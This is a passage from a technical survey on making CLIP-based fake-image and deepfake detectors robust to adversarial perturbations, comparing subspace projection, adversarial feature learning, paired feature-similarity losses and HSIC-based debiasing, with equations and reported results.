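$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat h,\; h - \hat h)$$

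L_adv is the classification loss on texts that PGD has perturbed in word-vector space, and it preserves the information about the label. The squared distance penalizes reconstruction error, which moves the r dimensions towards the directions in which the data vary most. The HSIC term reduces the statistical dependence between the parts that the map keeps and discards. It is meant to filter out perturbations that spread over both parts, because faithful reconstruction alone would leave some of them in.

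The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean texts and under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. The "best rival" is the strongest of four other defences.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, Subspace Defense | Attacked, ordinary fine-tuning | Attacked, best rival | Attacked, Subspace Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.1 | 92.3 | 5.3 | 71.0 | 78.6 |
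| AG News (news topics) | 94.7 | 93.8 | 14.7 | 36.0 | 49.3 |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 92.1 | 91.3 | 6.1 | 29.4 | 46.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.3 | 91.6 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 34.1 |

The projection lowered clean accuracy by at most about one point, although another defence did much better on QQP. TextFooler also needed an average of 2,674 queries per text on IMDB instead of 702. It queries the model with the projection in place, which makes this a fairer test than replaying attacks made against the undefended model. However, it searches by trial and error and does not follow gradients through the projection.

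The projection accounts for only part of the gain. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 78.6% to 34.7% without the projection, to 41.3% without the HSIC term, and to 45.5% without adversarial training. On SST-2, removing the HSIC term left accuracy at 26.5%, lower than the 29.4% left by removing the projection. Robustness and accuracy both peaked at 5 to 10 dimensions, and with more dimensions the projection let perturbations back in. In a separate comparison on SST-2 with 10 dimensions, adding a nonlinearity to the projection cut robust accuracy from 28.8% to 18.4%.

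This recipe probably would not carry over to a detector built on frozen CLIP embeddings. BERT had been fine-tuned on the classifier's own task, so its leading directions carried the label and a handful of them were enough. CLIP's leading directions mostly reflect what a picture shows, so keeping only the ten largest could discard the evidence of authenticity along with the attack. The outcome depends on the images, however, since the paintings in Asperti's study did separate along the two leading directions.

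### Deleting what the picture shows

Several recent detectors do the reverse and delete CLIP's leading directions to remove information about the picture's content, such as the object it shows or the identity of a face. This information can mislead a detector on images from a new generator. These detectors use the same projection and also have to preserve real-versus-fake information, although they do not address attacks.

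*NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses captions to find the content directions. Since CLIP learned to match images with captions, caption embeddings should point along the directions that encode an image's content. A captioning model, BLIP, describes every image in a batch, and CLIP's text encoder turns the descriptions into the rows of a matrix. SVD finds the directions these rows span, and the projection removes them from the image embeddings. The projected embeddings lie in the null space of the caption matrix, so their dot product with every caption embedding is zero. Each training batch has 32 images, so the projection removes at most 32 of 768 directions per batch.

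The projection preserves the real-versus-fake signal only to the extent that captions do not express it. A BLIP caption describes a dog on a beach, for example, but not whether a model generated the image. Training adds some protection because the encoder can learn to represent evidence of authenticity in directions that the projection keeps. Yan and colleagues fine-tune the image encoder with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, using a loss that draws together images with the same authenticity label and separates the others. NS-Net also builds its input from the image patches with the most and the least complex frequency content, because shrinking the image would blur fine traces.

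To check how much content the projection removed, Yan and colleagues had CLIP name the objects in ImageNet photographs without further training. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 15.4% after the projection, so much of the content was removed, but not all. On AIGCDetectBench, a benchmark with seventeen sets of fakes, NS-Net averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best earlier detector and 87.5% for NS-Net without the projection. Adding the projection to the detector of Ojha and colleagues raised its average accuracy on fakes from eight diffusion models from 66.8% to 80.7%. This last comparison leaves out real images, so part of the gain could come from scores shifting towards "fake".

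The gains also disappeared on some harder data. On SocialRF and CommunityAI, two test sets in the benchmark AIGIBench, NS-Net caught 18.4% and 8.9% of the fakes. The detector of Ojha and colleagues caught 55.5% and 51.2%, though it also mislabelled more real images. Yan and colleagues tested NS-Net under JPEG compression and blur, and its accuracy on AIGCDetectBench fell to between 79.6% and 88.8%. They did not test it under adversarial perturbation.

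Captions are unnecessary if CLIP's strongest directions already represent content. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, build on this with a method that they call Geometric Semantic Decoupling. They run two copies of CLIP side by side, one frozen and one that they fine-tune for detection. In each of the last four layers, an SVD of the frozen copy's patch vectors, which describe small blocks of the image, gives the 64 strongest directions. The method then subtracts part of the fine-tuned copy's features along them:

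$$\hat f = f - \lambda\,UU^\top f$$

The strength λ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the 64 directions. Each layer learns its own rule for setting λ.

Shuai and colleagues were motivated by a pattern in CLIP's errors. They fine-tuned CLIP on FaceForensics++, a dataset of manipulated face videos, and tested it on that dataset and two unfamiliar ones. On all three, the images it misclassified had a larger share of their features in the directions that distinguish one person from another than the images it classified correctly. Fine-tuning also had not weakened the grouping of faces by identity on the unfamiliar datasets. The average cosine similarity was higher for two images of the same person than for two images of different people, and fine-tuning increased this difference from 0.385 to 0.398 on one dataset and from 0.392 to 0.413 on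 the other.

Adding the method to CLIP raised average AUROC on five sets of face videos from 0.888 to 0.944. The gains with two other encoders, BLIP and SigLIP, were about 0.04 and 0.05. On the nineteen test sets where the linear layer of Ojha and colleagues had averaged 81.4%, the full detector reached 97.3%, but it also fine-tunes the whole encoder, so the subtraction accounts for only part of the difference. Limiting the subtraction to the last four layers helps protect real-versus-fake information. When Shuai and colleagues applied it to the first four, where CLIP represents texture and other fine detail, performance dropped substantially.

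In *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use training to choose which directions to remove. On five datasets of manipulated faces, they found that 32 of CLIP's 1,024 feature directions accounted for more than 75% of the variance of the patch vectors. Their method, SeLop, therefore learns a 32-dimensional subspace in each of the last twelve layers and removes it from the patch vectors. It does not apply this removal to the summary vector that the classifier uses. The rest of CLIP stays frozen, so only 0.39 million parameters are trained.

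Only the ordinary real-or-fake loss guides this training. If the deleted subspace starts to include useful evidence, the classifier makes more errors and the gradient moves the subspace away from that evidence. This protects evidence that helps on the training data, but not evidence that matters only for other kinds of fakes. SeLop still performed well on unfamiliar datasets. After training on FaceForensics++, its AUROC was 0.901 on Celeb-DF v2 and 0.853 on DFDC, compared with 0.763 and 0.742 for CLIP without the deletion.

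Wang and colleagues also trained a new linear classifier on features that kept only the deleted subspace in each layer. It reached AUROCs of 0.54 on both versions of Celeb-DF, 0.62 on DFD and 0.66 on DFDC. They describe this performance as near-random, which is fair for Celeb-DF, but on DFDC the deleted subspace clearly still carried some evidence of manipulation. It may carry more than these scores show, because feeding twelve layers with only 32 dimensions each could itself have damaged the features.

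Neither Shuai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations. Their robustness tests used ordinary distortions such as compression, blur and colour changes. The closest evidence comes from Effort, a detector that keeps CLIP's dominant directions fixed and learns to tell real from fake in the others. The attack by Li and colleagues still defeated Effort, so using evidence outside the content directions does not guarantee protection from attack.

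The worked example suggests why success at removing content is weak evidence that projection will work against attacks. At least in a well-matched dataset, a picture's subject has no particular connection with whether it is real, so the content directions should lie at a wide angle to the line between real and fake. But an attacker chooses the shift because it runs along that line.

### How much to delete

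With content as well, deleting more is not always better. Shuai and colleagues model the error on new data as a function of the strength λ:

$$R(\lambda) \approx R_0 + (1-\lambda)^2\,\Gamma_{\text{sem}} + \lambda^2\,(\Gamma_{\text{share}} + \Gamma_{\text{mis}})$$

Here Γ_sem is the harm done by misleading content that remains. Γ_share is the harm from deleting features that reflect both content and authenticity, and Γ_mis is the harm from estimating the directions wrongly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best strength:

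$$\lambda^* = \frac{\Gamma_{\text{sem}}}{\Gamma_{\text{sem}} + \Gamma_{\text{share}} + \Gamma_{\text{mis}}}$$

If the two harms from deletion together equal a quarter of Γ_sem, the best λ is 0.8. Full deletion is best only when both harms are zero. The formula shows why an intermediate strength can be best, but it doesn't predict which one, because the quadratic form is an assumption and nobody has measured the three quantities.

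The experiments weakly support subtraction. Shuai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen features at five subtraction strengths (λ) from 0 to 0.8. Its score on Celeb-DF v2 rose from 66.4 with no subtraction to 67.8 at the highest strength. On DFDC it peaked at 67.0 with λ = 0.2, then fell to 66.2. In the full detector, fixed strengths from 0.05 to 0.8 gave average accuracies between 83.0% and 83.9%, and the adaptive rule gave 84.2%. Subtracting along a single direction gave an average AUROC of 0.914, almost as high as the 0.917 with 64 directions.

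Partial deletion destroys no information, because the map I − λUUᵀ is invertible for any λ below 1. A linear classifier can undo it exactly by multiplying its weights along U by 1/(1 − λ), which is a factor of 5 when λ = 0.8. Partial deletion therefore only makes those directions harder to use within a limited amount of training. This may be enough to discourage reliance on content, but it protects only weakly against an attack, because a classifier that rescales its weights this way also restores the full effect of the shift.

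SeLop deletes its subspaces completely, and its results depend much more on how much it deletes. When it deleted subspaces in sixteen layers, raising the dimension of each subspace from 28 to 36 lowered AUROC on DFDC from 0.839 to 0.713. With twelve layers, the same change lowered AUROC on DFDC from 0.868 to 0.838 but raised it on Celeb-DF v2 from 0.883 to 0.901. No single setting was best on every dataset. Wang and colleagues chose 32 dimensions and twelve layers by comparing results on test sets, so their headline figures are somewhat optimistic.

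Gaintseva and colleagues found that a detector can work without most of the embedding. They deleted individual coordinates, which is a projection that discards axes of the embedding space. To choose which coordinates to delete, they left out each one in turn, trained a classifier on fakes from one generator, and tested it on fakes from another. They then dropped the coordinate whose absence gave the best score and repeated the process to produce an ordered list of coordinates to remove. They ran a second search with the generators swapped, and the final detector uses every coordinate that survived at least one search.

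The score kept rising until the search had removed more than 90% of the coordinates. Some of that rise must come from the search itself, because at every step it picks the best of hundreds of classifiers, all judged on the same pair of generators. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore evaluated the selected coordinates on other generators. The approach, together with a related method that selects parts of the encoder, improved average performance on unfamiliar generators by up to 6%.

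This suggests that a defender could delete much of an embedding and still detect fakes. But the evidence is for robustness to a change of generator, not to an attack. The detector relies most on the coordinates that remain, and an attacker who knows which ones were kept can concentrate on them.

### Learning the projection from altered pairs

Content removal does not use pairs of clean and altered versions of the same image, although a defender against attacks has many such pairs. *Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does use pairs, and treats lighting and style as the unwanted information. It starts from a CLIP detector fine-tuned on FaceForensics++, which had an AUROC of 0.98 on that dataset. Altering only the appearance of the face region reduced the AUROC to 0.817, and altering only the background reduced it to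 0.734, though neither change affects whether the face is genuine.

To make a pair, the method draws a rectangle or ellipse of random size at the centre of the image, then changes colour, contrast, blur or sharpness only inside the shape or only outside it. The shape is random because a mask that always followed the face would leave a recognisable edge for the detector to learn. The authenticity label stays the same, so any difference between the two embeddings reflects a sensitivity the detector should not have.

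Like Subspace Defense, the method keeps a small subspace and discards the rest. It learns a matrix Q with r columns and passes only QQᵀz to the classifier. One loss makes the projected features of each pair agree, and another keeps the columns of Q close to orthonormal. The classification loss acts on the projected features to protect the real-versus-fake information. Two further losses use a frozen copy of CLIP as a reference: one aligns the kept features with CLIP's semantics, and the other separates the discarded part from those semantics.

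This last choice is the opposite of the one in NS-Net, which deletes whatever aligns with a caption. Chen and colleagues still report gains on unfamiliar datasets and generators and on corrupted images. The two findings are compatible if content helps a detector handle changes in lighting but misleads it when the generator changes. Together, they mean that "semantic" directions are not always harmful to detection.

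The requirement that paired features agree is the most useful part for attack removal. With P = QQᵀ, it means that PΔ = 0 for every pair, which is the same condition that an SVD of paired differences is meant to satisfy. The learned version has the advantage that training balances this condition against the classification loss, so it can keep a direction that the detector needs. Chen and colleagues also fine-tune the encoder, so training may meet the condition partly by making the differences themselves smaller.

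A defender could replace the edited images with attacked ones and keep the rest of the method, but would have to compute new attacked images throughout training. Unlike a change of lighting, an attacker's best perturbation depends on the projection P, so each update to P would make the old attacked images less relevant. The method would then be a form of robust training, where subspace alignment is also used to fine-tune the encoder.

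## Adversarial feature learning: training features against a second network

A linear projection can only delete fixed directions, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attack label S from what remains. Adversarial feature learning instead trains a nonlinear map against a second network that predicts S, so the defender doesn't need to know in advance which parts of the embedding encode S.

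### The min-max objective

A feature extractor f, with parameters θ, turns an image into features. A classifier with parameters φ predicts real or fake from them, and the second network, with parameters ψ, predicts S from the same features. If L_Y and L_S are the two prediction losses, training looks for

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; L_Y(\theta,\phi) - \lambda L_S(\theta,\psi)$$

L_S has a minus sign in the objective, so maximising over ψ minimises L_S. For a fixed extractor, an ideal second network brings L_S down to R_S(f), the lowest loss any classifier can reach, and minimising over φ likewise brings L_Y down to R_Y(f). The objective is then R_Y(f) − λR_S(f), the general goal of a removal method. A badly trained second network has a loss above R_S(f), so the objective overstates how much information has been removed.

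With a step size μ, the gradient updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial \theta}\right), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \mu\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial \psi}$$

Only the extractor's update has a reversed sign. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) implements this reversal with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the second network. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so ordinary gradient descent on L_Y + L_S performs all three updates.

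The method was designed for domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labelled data of one kind and has to work on unlabelled data of another. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) relates the second network's error to a distance between the two kinds of data. If that network assigns a fraction e of held-out examples to the wrong kind, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 when the network is always right and 0 when it guesses at random.

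Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, applied the same theory to attacks, with clean and attacked images as the two kinds of data:

$$\text{attacked error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + c$$

Here d is a distance between the distributions of clean and attacked features, and c is the lowest sum of clean and attacked error that any one classifier can reach on those features. The game lowers the clean error and d, but not necessarily c. For the feature with values +1 and −1 whose sign every attack flips, the clean error and d are both zero. But any classifier that is right on a clean image is wrong on its attacked version, so c is 1 and the bound allows 100% error. The second network can't detect this failure because the clean and attacked features have the same distribution.

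### MAFL: hiding which generator made a fake

*Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of adversarial training to detect AI-generated images. Its method, Multidimensional Adversarial Feature Learning (MAFL), addresses two biases visible in plots of CLIP features. The original embeddings grouped images by subject rather than by authenticity, and training on real and fake images produced embeddings that grouped the fakes by generator. A detector that relies on either grouping can fail on new subjects or new generators.

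MAFL extracts features with CLIP's image encoder followed by a small multilayer network. A small classifier predicts real or fake from these features, and another small network, the bias network, learns the traits of each generator and of the images' content. Training alternates between updating only the bias network and updating the extractor and classifier together while the bias network stays fixed.

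The bias network gets a head start of five epochs, or passes through the training data. After that it receives three updates for every update of the extractor. The weight λ on the adversarial loss starts near zero and rises to 0.5 by epoch 50, so the classifier has time to learn before the pressure on the features becomes strong. The adversarial loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{entropy}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{reverse}}$$

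If the bias network assigns probabilities p to K generators, the entropy term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from the uniform distribution. It is zero when every generator gets probability 1/K.

The alignment term acts directly on the features. It averages 1 − cos(f_i, f_j) over all pairs of different fakes in a batch, so it pulls fakes together whatever their generator or subject. It is the term that most clearly suppresses content, since the other two use only generator labels.

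The bias network predicts which generator produced each fake, and the reversal term rewards features that lead it to a wrong answer. For each fake, the term sums −log p_k over all the wrong generators.

The entropy and reversal terms push on the features at different times. Suppose there are two generators and the bias network gives the true one probability p. The table shows the size of each loss's derivative with respect to the network's score (the difference between its two outputs), before weighting.

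| Probability on the true generator | Gradient reversal | MAFL entropy term | MAFL reversal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Gradient reversal gives the extractor almost no guidance when the second network is confidently right, which is when the features most need to change. MAFL's reversal term is strongest in that case, but with two generators it keeps lowering the true generator's predicted probability past 50%. If both terms average over images, their weighted sum is lowest when that probability is about 38%. A new classifier could then swap the answers and be right more often than chance, because reliably wrong predictions are as informative as reliably right ones.

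### What MAFL achieves, and which part does the work

Zhang and colleagues trained on about 20,000 images, with fakes from ProGAN and StyleGAN, and tested on fifteen generators, including seven diffusion models. MAFL averaged 90.03% accuracy. They report a gain of 10.89 percentage points, measured against NPR (79.14%), a detector based on relations between neighbouring pixels. The strongest earlier detector, Effort, averaged 87.13%, 2.90 points below MAFL. When the training fakes came from two diffusion models instead, MAFL reached 90.84% and the best rival 88.60%.

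Accuracy was still low on some generators. After training on ProGAN and StyleGAN, MAFL scored 68.38% on images from Midjourney, slightly below NPR's 71%.

The ablation used the same training and test data. "Ordinary game" is the symmetric version with gradient reversal.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and classifier, no game | 82.17 | 88.40 |
| Ordinary game | 85.30 | 92.31 |
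| Entropy and reversal terms | 85.40 | 93.48 |
| Entropy and alignment terms | 87.67 | 94.70 |
| Alignment and reversal terms | 87.71 | 94.59 |
| All three terms | 90.03 | 96.22 |

Removing the alignment term lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, about twice the drop from removing either of the other terms. Without it, MAFL is hardly better than the ordinary adversarial game. But the alignment term only compares fakes with one another and doesn't use the bias network. The ablation doesn't test alignment without the bias network, so it can't separate the benefit of the adversarial game from the benefit of pulling fakes together.

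MAFL also works with little data. Zhang and colleagues cut the training set from 640,000 images to 320, and accuracy stayed above 80% on images from diffusion models and generative adversarial networks. It was slightly lower on manipulated faces and on images from SAN, another generator. Part of this result probably comes from CLIP, because Cozzolino and colleagues had found that a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features needs only a handful of examples.

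The number of generators matters more. Accuracy was noticeably lower with only one generator in the training set, probably because the bias network then had no generators to tell apart.

MAFL removes generator and content bias but not attack-induced shifts. Its bias network is never given attacked images, and the robustness tests covered only JPEG compression and blur. Better performance on new generators also doesn't imply resistance to attack. Effort came within three points of MAFL on new generators, but the attack by Li and colleagues defeated Effort.

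### Predicting the attack instead of the generator

To serve as a defence, MAFL would need its second network to predict whether an image was attacked, or by which method. The training set would then need attacked versions of both real and fake images, whereas generator labels exist only for fakes. The alignment term would also have to change so that it pulls attacked fakes towards clean fakes and attacked real images towards clean real ones, while the two classes stay apart.

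As with a learned projection, the defender has to keep computing new attacked images as training changes the extractor. With a ten-step attack, every batch needs ten forward and backward passes through CLIP before training on it can begin. The defender therefore can't compute the attacked images' embeddings once and store them, which is what lets small classifiers on frozen CLIP train with so little compute.

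A second network that sees all the features together can also miss information within a class. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that removing a demographic attribute from the Adult census dataset as a whole left the attribute almost unreadable, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.58, but that a classifier could still predict it within one class with an AUROC of 0.85. Removing it separately within each class lowered that figure to 0.56. For attack removal, this favours giving the second network the authenticity label as well as the features, so that it compares attacked fakes only with clean fakes.

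Bashivan and colleagues trained features against a second network for ordinary object classification. For each batch, they update the extractor and classifier on clean images, then train the second network to distinguish clean features from attacked ones, given the class. Finally, they update the extractor so that the second network classifies attacked features as clean. The classifier never trains on attacked images, so all the robustness has to come from training the extractor against the second network.

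On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method reached 59.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 40.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrank from 19 points to about one (37.3% against 36.1%), which suggests that the method made damaging perturbations harder for PGD to find but did not eliminate them. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked version, reached 43.5% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was four points lower.

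Training features against a second network can also supplement adversarial training. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) added a gradient reversal layer and a clean-versus-attacked classifier to three versions of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, by 0.3 to 1.8 points on clean images and by 0.8 to 2.5 points under PGD attack.

*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a feature extractor against a second network that predicts which attack produced the image. The extractor learns features that push the second network towards assigning equal probabilities to all attacks, and a decoder then rebuilds a clean image from those features. Because the second network compares attacked images only with one another, training against it cannot bring them closer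 to clean ones. The decoder does this instead, using a loss that measures the pixel difference between each restored image and its clean original.

Training on two kinds of PGD also helped against other kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, an unseen attack that warps the image caused 36.8% error, compared with 42.9% under an earlier restoration method. But the defence was much weaker when the attacker took it into account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a targeted PGD attack caused 1.3% error when the attacker ignored the defence and 58.5% when the attacker computed gradients through it.

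None of these three defences used a real-versus-fake task, where the conflict between the two labels could be worse. A classifier can still recognise a cat from many features after an attack, but a real-versus-fake detector has weaker evidence to use.

### Pulling each attacked video towards its clean version

A defender who has pairs can do without a second network. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, trained detectors of manipulated face videos with the loss

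$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \big(1 - \cos(f(x), f(x_{\text{adv}}))\big) + 0.1\,\cos\big(f(x^{\text{real}}), f(x^{\text{fake}})\big)$$

L_class is the real-versus-fake loss on unattacked clips, adjusted for unequal class sizes. The middle term pulls each attacked clip x_adv towards its clean version x, whether the clip is real or fake. The last term pushes paired real and fake clips apart, to protect accuracy on unattacked videos.

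A map that gives every clip the same features would make the middle term zero, but the other two terms penalise it. Shrinking all the features doesn't help either, since the cosine depends only on their directions.

The middle term encourages pairwise invariance, while a game like MAFL's encourages distributional invariance. Such a game does not penalize the sign-flipping feature, but the middle term takes its maximum value of 2 for every image, because the cosine between each clean value and its attacked counterpart is −1. MAFL's alignment term also compares individual images, but they are different fakes rather than two versions of the same fake.

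Khan and colleagues tested the method on FaceForensics++, which contains four types of face manipulation. They trained on three types and tested on the fourth, repeating this with each type held out, and limited perturbations to 8/255. They used five-step PGD attacks in training and ten-step PGD attacks in testing. The table gives average AUROC, including under StatAttack, which makes the statistics of fakes resemble those of real images, and under a transfer attack computed on another network.

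| Training | No attack | PGD | StatAttack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.915 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.368 |
| Adversarial training | 0.784 | 0.735 | 0.636 | 0.805 |
| TRADES | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| Feature similarity | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.739 | 0.875 |

Feature similarity learning lost less than two points of AUROC on unattacked videos, while adversarial training lost 13. Feature similarity learning was also the most robust of the three defences under every attack in the table. The gains carried over to two other datasets: AUROC was 0.929 without an attack and 0.836 under PGD on DeeperForensics, and 0.894 and 0.817 on FaceShifter.

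An AUROC of 0.011 is far worse than guessing. The undefended detector scored almost every attacked fake as more real than the attacked real videos. The attack pushed each class towards the other, so reversing the detector's answers would have given an AUROC of 0.989. Reversal would not work as a defence, because an attacker who alters only fakes leaves the real videos unchanged, and there is no way to tell which answers to reverse.

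In the ablation, the paired term provided most of the protection. Under PGD on DeeperForensics, the classification loss alone gave an AUROC of 0.010, adding the paired term raised it to 0.813, and separating real from fake added another 0.023. The advantage over TRADES was smaller with two single-frame detectors, and for one of them, MesoNet, TRADES was slightly better under StatAttack and CW.

It is unclear from these results whether the same loss would work for a small map on top of frozen CLIP. Khan and colleagues trained a whole video network, whose early layers can learn to respond less to the perturbation. A map on top of a frozen encoder has to pull clean and attacked embeddings back together after the encoder has separated them. Bashivan and colleagues also had less success with a penalty on paired distances, which gave only about 80% accuracy under attack on MNIST and generalised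 weakly to new attacks.

### Unstable training and weak second networks

The game can fail to settle even in a very simple case. Let g be the gap between the average attacked and clean feature along one direction, and let u be the weight that a linear second network puts on that direction. Near the point where both are zero, with constants absorbed into the step size η, simultaneous updates are approximately

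$$u \leftarrow u + \eta g, \qquad g \leftarrow g - \eta u$$

The second network increases its weight u in the direction of the gap g, and the extractor pushes the gap the opposite way. When g reaches zero, u is still large, so the extractor overshoots and the gap opens on the other side. Each step multiplies u² + g² by 1 + η², so with η = 0.1 the pair is 64% further from the balance point after 100 steps. The adversarial updates alone make the features circle the balance point, though the classification loss and other parts of training can dampen this motion.

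The second network can also be too good, in which case its gradient vanishes. Bashivan and colleagues replaced the usual loss with that of the Wasserstein GAN, which is designed to avoid this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.4% to 59.4% under PGD, but by only three points under AutoAttack. MAFL's head start, extra updates and slowly rising λ are also meant to keep the two networks in balance.

A second network can also fail because it is too weak to find information that is still in the features. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a model to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from language and location. The second network's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new network with the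 same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. Accuracy was 64.5% without adversarial training, so adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the second network's score suggested.

They then tried to strengthen the second network, but widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help on this task. Tripling its weight λ raised the new network's accuracy to 60.2%, meaning more of the information was recoverable than before, and at λ = 5 the model no longer learned sentiment at all. Using five second networks at once lowered the new network's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model again failed to learn sentiment, so unstable training limited how far they could take this approach.

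Later work points to the same weakness. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that even logistic regression could recover attributes after adversarial training, and gives the second network's limited capacity as one possible cause. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), classifiers often recovered more of the hidden attribute after the features were reduced to fewer dimensions. Reducing dimensions cannot add information, so the classifiers trained on the full features did worse because they were hard to train.

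The type of classifier used to test for a feature matters too. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), decision trees could still detect a feature that linear classifiers could not. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore checks its results with several kinds of newly trained classifier.

The same check applies to attack removal. After training, the defender freezes the extractor and trains several new classifiers to predict S, separately for real and fake images. The defender then tests them on images not used to train the extractor or the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues support MAFL with feature plots and accuracy on new generators, but neither measures how well a new classifier could still identify the generator.

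The check measures only whether adversarial training met its objective of making S unpredictable from the features, not whether the detector is vulnerable. S may be predictable from a trace of the attack that the real-versus-fake classifier gives no weight, and the sign-flipping feature shows that a detector can be vulnerable even when S cannot be predicted. Kernel measures such as HSIC avoid the training problem by computing dependence on S directly from the features, without a second network.

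## Kernel debiasing: measuring and removing dependence on the attack

Kernel debiasing replaces the second network with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. It learns to transform the embeddings so that the output has low HSIC with the attack label S and high HSIC with the authenticity label Y.

### Kernels and HSIC

A kernel is a function k(a, b) that gives a number for how similar two items are. The linear kernel is the ordinary product ab, or the dot product if a and b are vectors. The Gaussian kernel is

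$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows beyond the width σ.

Every kernel is also a dot product, k(a, b) = φ(a)·φ(b), where φ turns an item into a list of features. For the linear kernel, φ leaves the item unchanged. For the Gaussian kernel, the list is infinitely long and includes nonlinear functions of the item, but computing k(a, b) gives the dot product without writing out the list.

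Covariance detects only linear relations. HSIC sums the squared covariances between every feature of one variable and every feature of the other. With Gaussian kernels on both variables, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

To estimate HSIC from n images, one fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities between the images' features, and a matrix L with the similarities between their labels. The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts the averages. The estimate is

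$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The result is large when images with similar features also tend to have similar labels. If the feature and the label are single numbers and both kernels are linear, it is simply the square of the sample covariance.

### Four images

This example uses a real image and a fake image, each in a clean and an attacked version. The label Y is −1 for real and +1 for fake, and the label S is −1 for clean and +1 for attacked. The table gives the HSIC, computed with linear kernels, between each of four possible features and each label.

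| Feature | Real, clean | Real, attacked | Fake, clean | Fake, attacked | HSIC with Y | HSIC with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 16/9 | 0 |
| Y + S | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 16/9 | 16/9 |
| Y(2 + S) | −1 | −3 | +1 | +3 | 64/9 | 0 |
| −YS | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For the feature Y, the products with the label Y add up to 4. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a covariance of 4/3, whose square is 16/9. The products with S are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to 0.

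The feature Y + S has the same HSIC with authenticity as Y does, but it also depends on the attack. It has the same value for the attacked real image and the clean fake, so no detector using this feature alone could separate them. Penalising HSIC with S during training favours a map that outputs Y over one that outputs Y + S.

Linear kernels can miss dependence on the attack. With a linear kernel, the HSIC between the feature Y(2 + S) and S is 0, even though S can be recovered from the feature's absolute value, which is 1 for clean images and 3 for attacked ones. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the feature, the HSIC rises to 0.41, while the HSIC between Y and S stays at 0.

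Every attack flips the sign of the last feature, −YS, but its HSIC with S is zero, so HSIC fails to detect it, just as a second network does. Its HSIC with Y is also zero, so an objective that rewards dependence on Y does not reward this feature. The HSIC with Y is zero because half of the images are attacked. If only 10% were, −YS would get 64% of the score that Y gets.

### The choice of kernel

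When S has two values, HSIC is proportional to another kernel measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the squared distance between the average φ of the attacked images and the average φ of the clean ones. With a linear kernel on S and a share p of attacked images, the relation in a large sample is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=4p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

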